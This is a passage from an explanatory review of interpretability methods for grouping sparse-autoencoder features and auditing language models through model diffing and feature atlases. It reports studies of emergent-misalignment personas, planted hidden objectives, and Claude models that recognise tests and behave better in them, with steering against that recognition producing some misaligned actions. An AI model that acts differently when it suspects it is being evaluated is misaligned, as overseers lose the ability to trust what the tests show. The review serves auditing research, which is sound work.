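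They then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The classifier scored 85 on a transformer's vectors. It scored at chance on those of an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, even though the LSTM was trained on the same data and had a stronger ten-number pattern.

For example, suppose a model represents each three-digit number by a single value, the last digit plus *B* times the number formed by the other two digits. If *B* = 0.01, then 437 becomes 7 + 0.43 = 7.43. Every number ending in 7 falls between 7 and 8, so the last digit is easy to read. If *B* = 5, then 437 and 442 both become 222 (7 + 215 and 2 + 220), so the last digit can't be read from the value. The last digit contributes just as much as before, so the repeating pattern is equally strong, but variation from the other digits hides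 it.

Grouping features by appearance would put the LSTM's number features with the transformer's, but grouping them by what the rest of the network could easily read would separate them. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one drawn from the same overall frequencies, the pattern remained but the last digit became unreadable. The pattern alone therefore reflects little more than how often numbers occur.

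### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

All known life descends from a common ancestor, so biologists can look for homologies between any two species. Llama and Qwen have no common ancestor because each was trained from its own random weights. Classifying features by descent would therefore produce a set of small, separate family trees.

A model can also have two parents. The distilled Llama model started with one model's weights and was trained on another's reasoning, and developers sometimes average the weights of two fine-tuned models to make a third. Galichin and colleagues describe work by Ward and colleagues (2025) which suggests that the parent that supplies the weights can matter even for behaviour learned from the other. In that work, a direction that makes a model backtrack while reasoning was already present in the base model, and training on another model's reasoning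 strengthened it.

Developers usually record which model they started from, so AI researchers can trace ancestry more easily than biologists, who have to infer it. But AI researchers have more trouble identifying the parts to compare. Biologists can point to physical parts such as bones, while the latents in a dictionary depend on its size and random seed, so two researchers may disagree about which parts there are.

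### Families by construction, direction and effect

*Zoom In* presents an early classification made by hand. It sorts the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families, based on the images that activate each neuron and its connections to neighbouring layers. Many families contain neurons that detect the same thing in different orientations or colours. In some families, the neurons are also built the same way. For example, neurons in one family detect edges regardless of their exact position or which side is darker, by combining simpler edge detectors that respond to opposite arrangements of light and dark.

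The team called its families ad hoc. It suspected that some were real and others only convenient. Many neurons in the fifth layer fitted none of them well. The best evidence for the families was that similar ones turned up in other image models. The team also noted that a classification can be useful before there is a theory to explain it, as the classification of species was before the theory of evolution.

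Millions of latents cannot be sorted by hand, so Templeton and colleagues looked at which decoder directions lie close together in Claude 3 Sonnet. The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are farther still. They also found clusters for particular diseases, vaccines and weakened immune systems around an immunology latent. Latents for legal and social immunity were well apart from these medical clusters.

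These neighbourhoods change with the size of the dictionary. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the next and eleven in the largest, and a group of earthquake latents appears only in the two larger ones. Families are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. A dictionary with *n* live latents had roughly an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in *n* tokens, whether it was a chemical element, a city, an animal or a food. A family may therefore have gaps only because its missing members are rare in text.

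They also list latents by subject, including famous people, countries, code syntax and positions in a list, but only as a sample of what the dictionaries contain.

Latents can also be grouped by what they do to the output. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) classifies dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens and which researchers often dismiss as training noise. Two of its classes concern the output: latents that regulate how uncertain the next-token prediction is, and latents that promote particular letters. Others concern the input, such as position in the text or part of speech. Using both criteria is useful for exploration, but a latent could belong to one class by its input and to another by its effect. The month-name latents in *SharedSAE* did not work for steering, which shows that a latent's input and effect can differ.

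### Grouping features by their history

*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying features by when they appear in training and how long they last. To follow features through training, the researchers studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven points, from random weights to the finished model, and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of four layers at each point.

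1. Run the model from two successive points in training on the same 20,000 tokens.
2. Pair latents one to one by the correlation of their activity, and keep pairs that reach at least 0.5.
3. Count an unmatched latent at the later point as born, and one at the earlier point as dead.
4. Join successive matches into a lineage.

A persistent carrier is a lineage that was stable at four or more of the six points after the start. There were 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. By step 1,000 of 143,000, 73 per cent of those in the smaller model and 59 per cent of those in the larger had appeared. Their activity settled early, but their decoder directions kept changing for most of training.

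The team tested whether the carriers matter by replacing all of them at once with their average values. In Pythia-160M, this raised the next-token loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for similarly broad but less persistent latents and no increase for narrow ones. The uncertainty ranges of the first two figures overlap, but the difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14. Nearly all of the increase in Pythia-160M came from 19 carriers with poor labels, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text. Removing the 32 carriers with good labels had no measurable effect.

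The team also arranged latents by containment. It linked a broad latent to a narrower one if the broad one was active on enough of the narrower one's tokens to keep chance links rare. The carriers and the latents below them formed a core graph with 916 links, which covered 64 per cent of Pythia-160M's active latents by the end of training.

Containment in such a graph can mean that one latent represents a special case of a more general kind, as in a taxonomy, or only that one thing usually occurs with another. A saddle usually appears with a horse, for example, but it is not a kind of horse. Stecher and colleagues call a link taxonomic if the two latents share at least four of their eight most activating tokens, and predictive otherwise. By this test, 99.6 per cent of the 916 links were predictive and only about four were taxonomic.

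Their worked example starts from latent 4795 in layer 8, which responds to words that open and frame a sentence, such as "Although", "Despite" and "However". One latent below it responds to pronouns at the start of concessive sentences and could be seen as a special case. Another responds to past-tense verbs such as "played" and "crowned", which are not a kind of framing word. That link means only that the framing latent is usually active where the verb latent is. The team considered only three of the seven broadest latents directly below 4795 to be special cases of it.

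The figure of 99.6 per cent probably overstates the point. A latent for animals might respond most to "animals" and "wildlife", and one for dogs to "dog" and "puppy". They could share none of their top eight tokens even though every dog is an animal. Of the links outside the core, 95.2 per cent also counted as predictive under the test, so it finds few taxonomic links anywhere. The worked example is better evidence because the team judged its meanings directly.

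Another weakness is that each dictionary was trained on at most 256,000 activations, while Ghosh and colleagues found that most latents had not settled after 50 million. Some births and deaths may therefore be due to chance in the dictionary's training. Repeating the analysis with other seeds changed the number of carriers by no more than 12 per cent, but they may not have been the same carriers.

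### Tree, graph or several classifications?

Containment also misleads in dictionaries built to have a hierarchy. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, describe a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It covers two latents for more specific times, but also one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it happens to be weakly active on those words. They add a second condition. A linear classifier learns a direction *t* that detects when the narrow latent is active. If *c* and *p* are the decoder directions of the narrow and the broad latent, the score is

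*S* = min(*t* · *c*, *t* · *p*).

If the two products are 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.5. If the broad latent's direction is unrelated to the concept, its product is close to 0 and so is the score, even if the containment is complete. The political latent scored far lower than the two time latents.

Cao and colleagues train a dictionary in the form of a tree, where each latent has one parent and can be active only when the parent is. The training setup guarantees this pattern, so finding it in the dictionary isn't evidence that the model itself has a hierarchy. A tree also forces a choice when a concept belongs in more than one group, as an egg belongs with both chickens and food.

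*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) groups features in a graph where each feature can have several parents. Besides containment, it requires that a child be more specific than its parent, that siblings resemble each other, and that a parent usually be active together with one of its children. Of the six kinds of sparse autoencoder tested on image data, most produced hierarchies only two levels deep. The kind with an imposed hierarchy met the requirements on joint activity, but its groupings had little meaning.

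The groups that did make sense reflected the model's training as much as the world. One dictionary for CLIP, an image model that learned from captions, grouped angels with birds, probably because of their wings. It also grouped swimming pools with billiards tables, since "pool" can refer to either in English. These groups are a fair description of CLIP, but a model trained only on images might group the same things differently.

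Within one model, a graph fits the evidence better than a tree. Across models, several parallel classifications would be more useful than one, for the same reason that Trott compares circuits on five separate axes.

| Grouped by | Example of a kind | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | Edge detectors that ignore position | Someone has to trace each circuit |
| Direction or meaning | Places in San Francisco | Members change with dictionary size |
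| Effect on output | Latents that promote particular letters | Can conflict with grouping by input |
| Time of appearance | Persistent carriers | Requires copies of the model from during training |
| Descent | Latents a chat model inherits | Applies only within one family of models |

### When is a grouping more than convenient?

A grouping is less likely to be arbitrary if it persists when the method that produced it changes. Sun and colleagues tested dense latents this way by removing the part of activation space that those latents occupy and training a new dictionary on what was left. Far fewer dense latents appeared, so the group seems to reflect something in the model. The test gives less evidence about the classes within the group.

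A stronger test of a grouping is whether it can be used to predict new findings. Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table and predicted the properties of the missing elements, several of which chemists later found. Similarly, a vision model that has curve detectors for most orientations should also have them for the rest, with their connections rotated to match. For language models, a researcher could group latents by what activates them, study the effects of half the group, and try to predict the effects of the other half. Success would mean that the kind carries information beyond the criterion used to define it. The predictions would count as evidence only if they were more accurate than predictions from random groups of latents that are active equally often.

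Kinds defined outside the model do not depend on a dictionary. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) starts from 63 measures that specialists already use to read recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They fall into six families, such as signal strength by frequency and relations between electrodes. Each measure has a formula, so its family does not change with a random seed. The researchers looked for every measure in three models on five clinical tasks, then removed it to see whether performance fell. They found the measure in 90 per cent of the 945 combinations, and removing it lowered performance in 69 per cent. Frequency measures did best, but every family contributed.

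On average, a simple classifier using only the confirmed measures recovered 79 per cent of the models' advantage over random inputs, but on detecting stress it recovered 56 per cent. The rest may come from features that specialists have never named, which a classification fixed in advance cannot include.

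## What can an auditor learn by comparing two models' features?

Comparing two models' features can reveal a difference in behaviour that nobody thought to test for. With behavioural tests, someone has to suspect that a model flatters its users before writing prompts that would show it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken comparing models, known as model diffing, to the way programmers review a new version of a program by checking only what changed. They suggest it might have revealed the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before the public received it, though that example is hypothetical.

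### A model and its own fine-tune

The easiest comparison is between a model and its own fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, so it should change the model less (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*). Many unwanted behaviours, such as sycophancy, also arise during fine-tuning.

Some latents exist in both versions but become more active after fine-tuning. Running one dictionary on both models is enough to find them. Finding a latent that only one version uses takes a crosscoder, which has a single value for each latent but a separate direction in each model. If latent *i* has the direction *dᵢA* in model A and *dᵢB* in model B, its relative decoder norm is

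*R* = ‖*dᵢA*‖ / (‖*dᵢA*‖ + ‖*dᵢB*‖).

Norms of 3 and 1 give 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the latent contributes equally to both reconstructions, and 1 means it contributes only to model A's. Minder and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which gives 0.83 for the same norms. They call a latent chat-only if its direction in the base model is at most a fifth as long as its direction in the chat model.

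### Differences that come from the sparsity penalty

A short direction in the base model is good evidence that a feature is exclusive to the other model only if nothing else in training could have shortened it. The original crosscoder's L1 penalty can. For each latent, the penalty is the latent's value times the total length of its directions, and Minder and colleagues show that this can make a shared feature look exclusive in two ways.

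They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has a value of 1, the penalty has a weight of 1, and a model contains the feature with strength *s*. Training picks the decoder length *d* that minimises (*s* − *d*)² + *d*. That length is *s* − 0.5, or zero if *s* is below 0.5. A feature with strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets lengths of 2.5 and 0. Its relative decoder norm is 1, even though both models have the feature.

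The other is latent decoupling, in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent together represent a feature that both models have. Suppose both models have the feature at full strength, with directions of length 2. One shared latent adds 2 + 2 = 4 to the penalty for each unit of activity. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on the same tokens add 2 each, for the same total, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the team found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

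To detect both faults, the team found the scaling factor that made each chat-only latent's contribution best fit the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model's activations. The ratio of the first factor to the second is about 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and about 1 for one equally present in both. Calculating this ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses distinguishes the two faults. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder were not specific to the chat model.

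Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK largely fixed this. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so training doesn't push weak directions to zero. It also limits how many latents can be active, which discourages using two for one feature. Most chat-only latents in the new crosscoder passed the test.

They also had more effect on predictions. The team added latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the top latents with the most exclusive norms closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while adding the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the more exclusive half did no better than the less exclusive half.

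The surviving latents correspond to recognisable parts of an assistant's behaviour. One is active when a user states something false. Another has an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". About 40 per cent are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

Even the full set of latents closed only 59 per cent of the gap over whole responses. An auditor also can't use a crosscoder to distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that is now active in new places.

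### Latents that become more active

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. To study it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI ran one dictionary on GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning, looked for latents whose activity had changed, and tested them by steering. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers could induce or reduce the misalignment with single latents that resembled a persona.

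A latent may become more active after fine-tuning only because of the subject of the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on harmless data from the same field. For example, bad medical advice might raise a latent for medicine from 0.2 to 0.9 and a latent for a villainous character from 0.1 to 0.6. If good medical advice also raises the medicine latent to 0.9 but leaves the villain latent at 0.1, the two tuned models differ by 0 on the medicine latent and 0.5 on the villain latent. The method keeps the 200 latents with the largest rise in each field, and people then choose among them by label, preferring latents that rise in several fields.

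These comparisons start from a model that is already misaligned, so they can't show whether the persona was there beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* therefore extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and argues that fine-tuning uses a persona the original model already had. If so, an auditor who looked only for latents unique to the fine-tuned model would probably miss it.

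### Feature comparisons in system cards

Anthropic has used the method on models it was about to release. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the public report on that model's tests, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the autoencoder still worked on other snapshots, then compared an early snapshot with the final one.

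On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most. One of these latents promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the rise there. The model had apparently become better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

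Anthropic tested this by steering against 14 directions, including four latents from the comparison. Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, and its responses mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time. Steering against any of the directions made these mentions less frequent. Steering against some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios, while steering with ten random latents at the same strength led to none. The model's perfect score was therefore partly due to its recognising the test, although the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often even without steering, in about 11 per cent of the scenarios.

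This is probably the most consequential use of model diffing so far, but it wasn't a discovery from nothing, because the model was already saying aloud that it suspected a test. A second method in the same system card reached a similar result without any features. It scores each possible next token as

new + *α*(new − old),

where "new" and "old" are the scores from the two models. If a token scores 5 in the new model and 3 in the old one, *α* = 1 raises it to 7, which exaggerates whatever has changed. The exaggerated model pointed out tests more often, and often earlier in its response. What the latents added was evidence from the prompts alone and a set of directions to steer against. They also came mixed with less useful entries. On the scenarios measured from prompts alone, the sixth-largest rise belonged to a latent for colons after field names in a data format.

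Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how hard such lists can be to interpret. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, a latent for "narrative storytelling prose" had the second-largest rise, and one for "refusal of harmful or manipulative instructions" had the fifth-largest fall. The model had low rates of misbehaviour despite the drop in the refusal latent. Anthropic says the significance of these trends is unclear and suggests that the model may increasingly be treating the scenarios as stories or role-play.

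The practice continued with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, whose alignment assessment has a separate section on "white-box model diffing". In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour so far.

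### Comparing unrelated models

Many new models have no earlier version that outsiders can compare them with. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders to find differences between models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

An ordinary crosscoder is poorly suited to finding features that only one model has, even with BatchTopK. A latent for French text takes up one place among the active latents whether it works in both models or only in Llama. If it works in both, it lowers two reconstruction errors instead of one, so training favours shared latents. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, no latent was fully exclusive to either model. Even the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of only 0.89.

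Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) sets aside latents in advance for differences between the models. It reserves 5 per cent of its 131,072 latents for Llama and 5 per cent for Qwen, and the models share the other 90 per cent. The crosscoder encodes and reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's latents and the shared ones. Errors in reconstructing Qwen's activations therefore don't affect Llama's latents and can't push them towards features that the models share.

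The division did not worsen reconstruction, since both designs explained 81.7 per cent of the variance. But every latent in the Llama group has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1, whether or not Qwen has the same feature. An auditor therefore needs evidence other than the norm to show that a latent is exclusive to Llama.

### A test with known answers

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the DFC on artificial data, where they knew which concepts were exclusive. They made 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Of these, 51 were exclusive to each model and the rest were shared. Each activation was the sum of a few concepts at random strengths, plus a little noise. They applied a random linear map and a shift to model B's shared concepts to imitate the difference between two architectures. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity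 above 0.8 with it.

The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or a design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that reserves some latents for shared features. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the usual situation in real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC.

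But it usually produced more false positives. Some were latents for shared concepts that appeared in a group reserved for one model, and others matched no concept at all. The test was also easier for every design in one respect, because a linear map always related the two models' shared concepts. This may not be true of real models.

### Scoring exclusivity by steering

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score that doesn't depend on the crosscoder.

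1. Fit a linear map between the two models' activations by model stitching, as Chen and colleagues did.
2. Carry a latent's direction from its own model into the other one.
3. Steer each model with its version of the direction, at ten strengths, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?".
4. Ask Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
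5. Subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 therefore means the effect did not carry over. One Llama latent made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so it scored 5. Another made both models fixate on the word "problem" and scored 1. Among latents with readable labels and clear steering effects, those from the DFC's exclusive groups scored 5 more often than the most exclusive latents of the ordinary crosscoder.

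The floating islands example also shows the score's main weakness. Qwen surely has some representation of islands, so a top score may mean only that the linear map carried this direction over badly and that the steering disrupted the model, especially since Claude was instructed to ignore any loss of coherence. A random sample of latents with perfect scores includes other concepts that one would expect both models to represent: hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django for Qwen.

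Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that one model has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other, not that the other model lacks the concept.

### What the comparisons found

Qwen's group included a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding this latent's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to poorer countries. Adding one of these made Qwen bring up the party's position in response to the prompt "What's on your mind?"

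Llama's group contained a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Adding it changed a balanced answer into one that asserted American superiority, while subtracting it had no clear effect.

Each of the two main latents was then tested on 30 prompts, with Claude rating the answers. Steering had a strong effect in the latent's own model and almost none in the other. The steered Llama described the United States even when asked to describe Italy, which is evidence against a general latent for national pride. Steered Qwen likewise brought up the Communist Party when asked about controversies in other countries.

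GPT-OSS-20B had a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Adding the latent's direction made the model decline to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Subtracting it made the model attempt song lyrics and book passages that it would otherwise refuse, though it mostly invented them. Another latent made the model announce that it was ChatGPT. The DeepSeek model also had a CCP latent, but this is not fully independent confirmation, because the model is a further-trained version of Qwen3-8B and may have inherited the feature.

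Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political latents, and they describe only the copyright latent as a difference they did not know about beforehand. The crosscoder's contribution was to suggest what to test, since ordinary prompts could then confirm that the models differ. The study compared the DFC only with other crosscoders, and someone carefully reading both models' answers to a broad set of prompts might also have noticed the refusals.

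### From 13,000 latents to five

Most of the latents in the exclusive groups didn't help the auditors understand how the models differ. Here is how the number of candidates fell in the comparison of Llama and Qwen.

| Stage | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latents in the exclusive group | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still active after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also with a label that predicts activity well | 5,129 | 4,133 |
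| Flagged by Claude as possibly important | 251 | 351 |
| Highlighted as a difference, with clear steering | 4 | 1 |

Most of the 602 flagged latents concern violence, sexual content, hacking and similar subjects. Many come in pairs. For example, Qwen's group and Llama's group each contain a latent for hacking, although both models refuse such requests in much the same way. These pairs are probably false positives, or cases where the two models handle the same thing through different internal processes.

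The flagging step also limits which unsuspected differences an auditor will find. The crosscoder doesn't need a list of concerns, but Claude's instructions included one, which named censorship, deception and medical misinformation, among others, and ended with a catch-all. A person would probably never see a strange difference that had a harmless-sounding label. Claude also wrote the labels and judged the steering, so a blind spot in Claude could affect all three steps. The researchers compared 25 of Claude's exclusivity ratings with their own judgement.

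Whether a feature appears depends on the random seed and on the size of the exclusive groups, which must be chosen before training. The researchers trained the 5 per cent version three times and every other version once.

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 runs |
| American exceptionalism | – | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
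| Chinese lending | – | – | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |

Even the top row depends on judging that different labels describe the same feature. In one run the label was about Chinese dissidents and persecuted religious groups, and in another it was about authoritarian governments in general.

### Is a missed feature worse than a false alarm?

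Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an auditor should accept the extra false positives. The auditor can rule out a false alarm with some time spent on steering and further tests, but a dangerous feature that nobody notices may be released with the model. They therefore recommend using the DFC as a first screen and checking every finding with other methods.

The argument is sound if checking takes few resources and the screen misses little. The first condition holds at this scale. Training took about a day on one graphics processor, after another day of collecting activations on three, and each comparison needed about 500,000 queries to Claude. The second condition is doubtful. If a single run has a two-in-three chance of finding a feature such as American exceptionalism, it would miss that feature a third of the time, while three independent runs would find it at least once about 96 per cent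 of the time (1 − 1/27). An auditor who is seriously concerned about missing a feature should therefore train several DFCs and accept several times as many false alarms.

In early experiments, the DFC also had trouble comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions, which would seem to be the easiest case. It produced "mirror features", a problem that earlier crosscoder studies had also encountered. For a developer checking its own update, there is better evidence for using a BatchTopK crosscoder or a simple ranking of changes in activity.

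The evidence for unrelated models comes from two pairs, with no model larger than 20 billion parameters. Comparing two models also can't show which one is unusual. GPT-OSS-20B's copyright latent was exclusive relative to one DeepSeek model, but auditors would need to check other models to tell whether GPT-OSS is unusual in having these refusals or DeepSeek is unusual in lacking them.

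## Can a new model be audited against a library of known features?

An auditor can attach a new model to an existing library of features and keep the library's labels if the model's activations are available. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, by Rui Wu and Tong Che, reports the most direct test so far. Their library brought a planted behaviour to the top of the list more reliably than two other kinds of dictionary did, but the testers already knew which prompts triggered the behaviour. Wu and Che compare each new model with a panel of four others rather than with just one, which gives some idea of what is unusual about it.

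### Building the atlas and attaching a model

Wu and Che used five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained two atlases, each on four of the five models, so the fifth could serve as the new model. Atlas A leaves out Mistral, and Atlas B leaves out Qwen. The method has four stages.

1. Train the atlas, a crosscoder that turns the four panel models' activations on the same text, *h*₁ to *h*₄, into one sparse code, *z* = BatchTopK(*E*(*h*₁, …, *h*₄)), with 65,536 latents. The decoder for model *i* rebuilds its activation as *Dᵢz*, and training minimises the sum of the four unexplained shares.
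2. Have a language model label the latents once. The atlas also stores a support score for each panel model, the logarithm of the length of the latent's decoder direction relative to that model's median.
3. Attach the new model. Freeze the atlas, run the panel and the new model on the same neutral text, and fit one matrix *D*★ that brings *D*★*z* as close as possible to the new model's activation *h*★. This is an ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights.
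4. Train a second, smaller dictionary on the residual, *r* = *h*★ − *D*★*z*, which is whatever the atlas fails to explain. Its latents need new labels.

Suppose an atlas has one latent for desserts and one for advertising, and the new model's activations have two dimensions. The fitted decoder gives desserts the direction (1, 0) and advertising the direction (0, 1). At the end of a question about party food, the panel's code is 2 for desserts and 0 for advertising, so the atlas predicts (2, 0). If the new model's activation is (2, 3), the second dictionary must account for the residual, (0, 3).

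An entry in the finished atlas is close to the kind of catalogue entry this field has lacked. Latent 60332 in Atlas A, for example, has the description "Phishing, tracking, rumor-spreading, and other deceptive or harmful requests" and support scores of 0.74 for OLMo, 0.59 for Llama, 0.46 for Gemma and 0.13 for Qwen. Attaching Mistral added a score of 0.49 and left the rest of the entry unchanged. Qwen's low score is weak evidence about phishing in particular, because Qwen also scores between 0.12 and 0.15 on the other three latents that Wu and Che print from this atlas.

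### How well do new models fit?

The atlas fits both Mistral and Qwen worse as new models than as panel members. The table shows the share of variance the atlas leaves unexplained and how much a model's next-token loss rises when the atlas's reconstruction replaces the model's activations.

| | Unexplained, in the panel | Unexplained, held out | Rise in loss, in the panel | Rise in loss, held out |
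| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Wu and Che interpret Qwen's poor fit as a measure of how much of Qwen lies outside the panel. They argue that the atlas can represent Qwen, since it fits Qwen much better when Qwen is included in the panel. The reconstruction also disturbs Qwen's predictions about seven times as much when Qwen is held out as when it is included, and this gap is far larger than the variation between three training runs.

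But holding a model out raised the unexplained share by 0.24 for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen, so that share alone doesn't show that Qwen is unusual. Some of each increase probably comes from the method, because a panel member's own activations help determine the code used to reconstruct it, while a held-out model's code is based only on other models' activations. In SharedSAE, reconstruction improved considerably when new models had their own encoders as well as decoders. An unexplained share of 0.73 therefore doesn't mean that the atlas lacks 73 per cent of Qwen's features.

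The shared latents can still be useful in a model that wasn't used to build the atlas. Wu and Che found the latents that best separate refusing a harmful request from complying with it, and steered each new model with up to ten of them, using the directions from the decoder fitted to that model. Out of 100 harmful requests, Mistral's refusals rose from 28 to 58 and Qwen's from 74 to 98. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

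### The planted objectives

To test whether the residual dictionary can reveal hidden objectives, Wu and Che planted three in the held-out models. They trained LoRA adapters, small add-ons to the weights, that made a model promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, argue for Ptolemy's epicycles (an ancient account of how the planets move), or advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity. They planted each objective separately in Mistral and Qwen, producing six altered models.

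Each altered model's answers reflected its planted objective on the audit prompts but not on the control prompts. For each model, Wu and Che fitted a new decoder on neutral text, computed the residuals on the model's prompts and answers, and trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on those residuals. They ranked the latents by how much more active they were on the audit transcripts than on the controls. The highest-ranked latent represented the planted objective in every run. In the dessert audit, top-ranked latents responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes".

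For each of the three altered Mistral models, they also trained a sparse autoencoder on that model alone and a crosscoder on that model and Llama.

| Method | Training for each new model | Average rank of the first relevant latent | Activity on audit text relative to controls (median of top six latents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas and residual dictionary | 52,622 tokens for the decoder, 360 transcripts for the dictionary | 1 | 8.5 times |
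| Crosscoder with Llama | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 times |
| Dictionary for the altered model alone | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 times |

The two alternatives did represent the objectives. Their top latents separated the audit transcripts from the controls slightly more sharply than the atlas's did, but other latents ranked above the relevant one. Their average ranks also varied by about five or six places between runs. An auditor who read the top 20 latents from any of the three methods would probably have found most of the objectives.

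Wu and Che think the atlas did better because it removes ordinary words and standard assistant phrases, which then no longer take up the top places. This is plausible, but the methods also differed in their training data. For the dessert in Mistral, the residual dictionary was trained on 17,056 tokens, 59 per cent of them from transcripts in which the model was promoting mousse. A dictionary trained on that data would probably learn a latent for mousse even without the atlas being subtracted first. A comparison with an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same few hundred transcripts would settle this, but Wu and Che don't report one. They also didn't rerun the alternatives on Qwen.

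A larger problem is that the test starts from prompts already sorted by whether they trigger the behaviour. Anyone could notice the mousse by reading the two sets of answers. In a real audit nobody has sorted the prompts, and a model that misbehaves on one prompt in ten thousand might not misbehave once in a few hundred transcripts. The result is good evidence that the residual dictionary can locate a known behaviour inside a model, but it doesn't yet show that the dictionary can discover behaviours nobody has noticed.

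### Do the latents cause the behaviour?

A latent may be much more active when a model misbehaves without contributing to the misbehaviour. OpenAI warns of this in an account of its own audits with sparse autoencoders, and prefers to select latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one affects the output. To test whether the six top-ranked latents had a causal role, Wu and Che steered the model by subtracting a combination of their decoder directions at every token it generated.

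| Steering strength | Answers that pursue the objective |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 16 | 0% |

These are averages over all six altered models. Steering only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64, so the objective seems to act while the model is writing.

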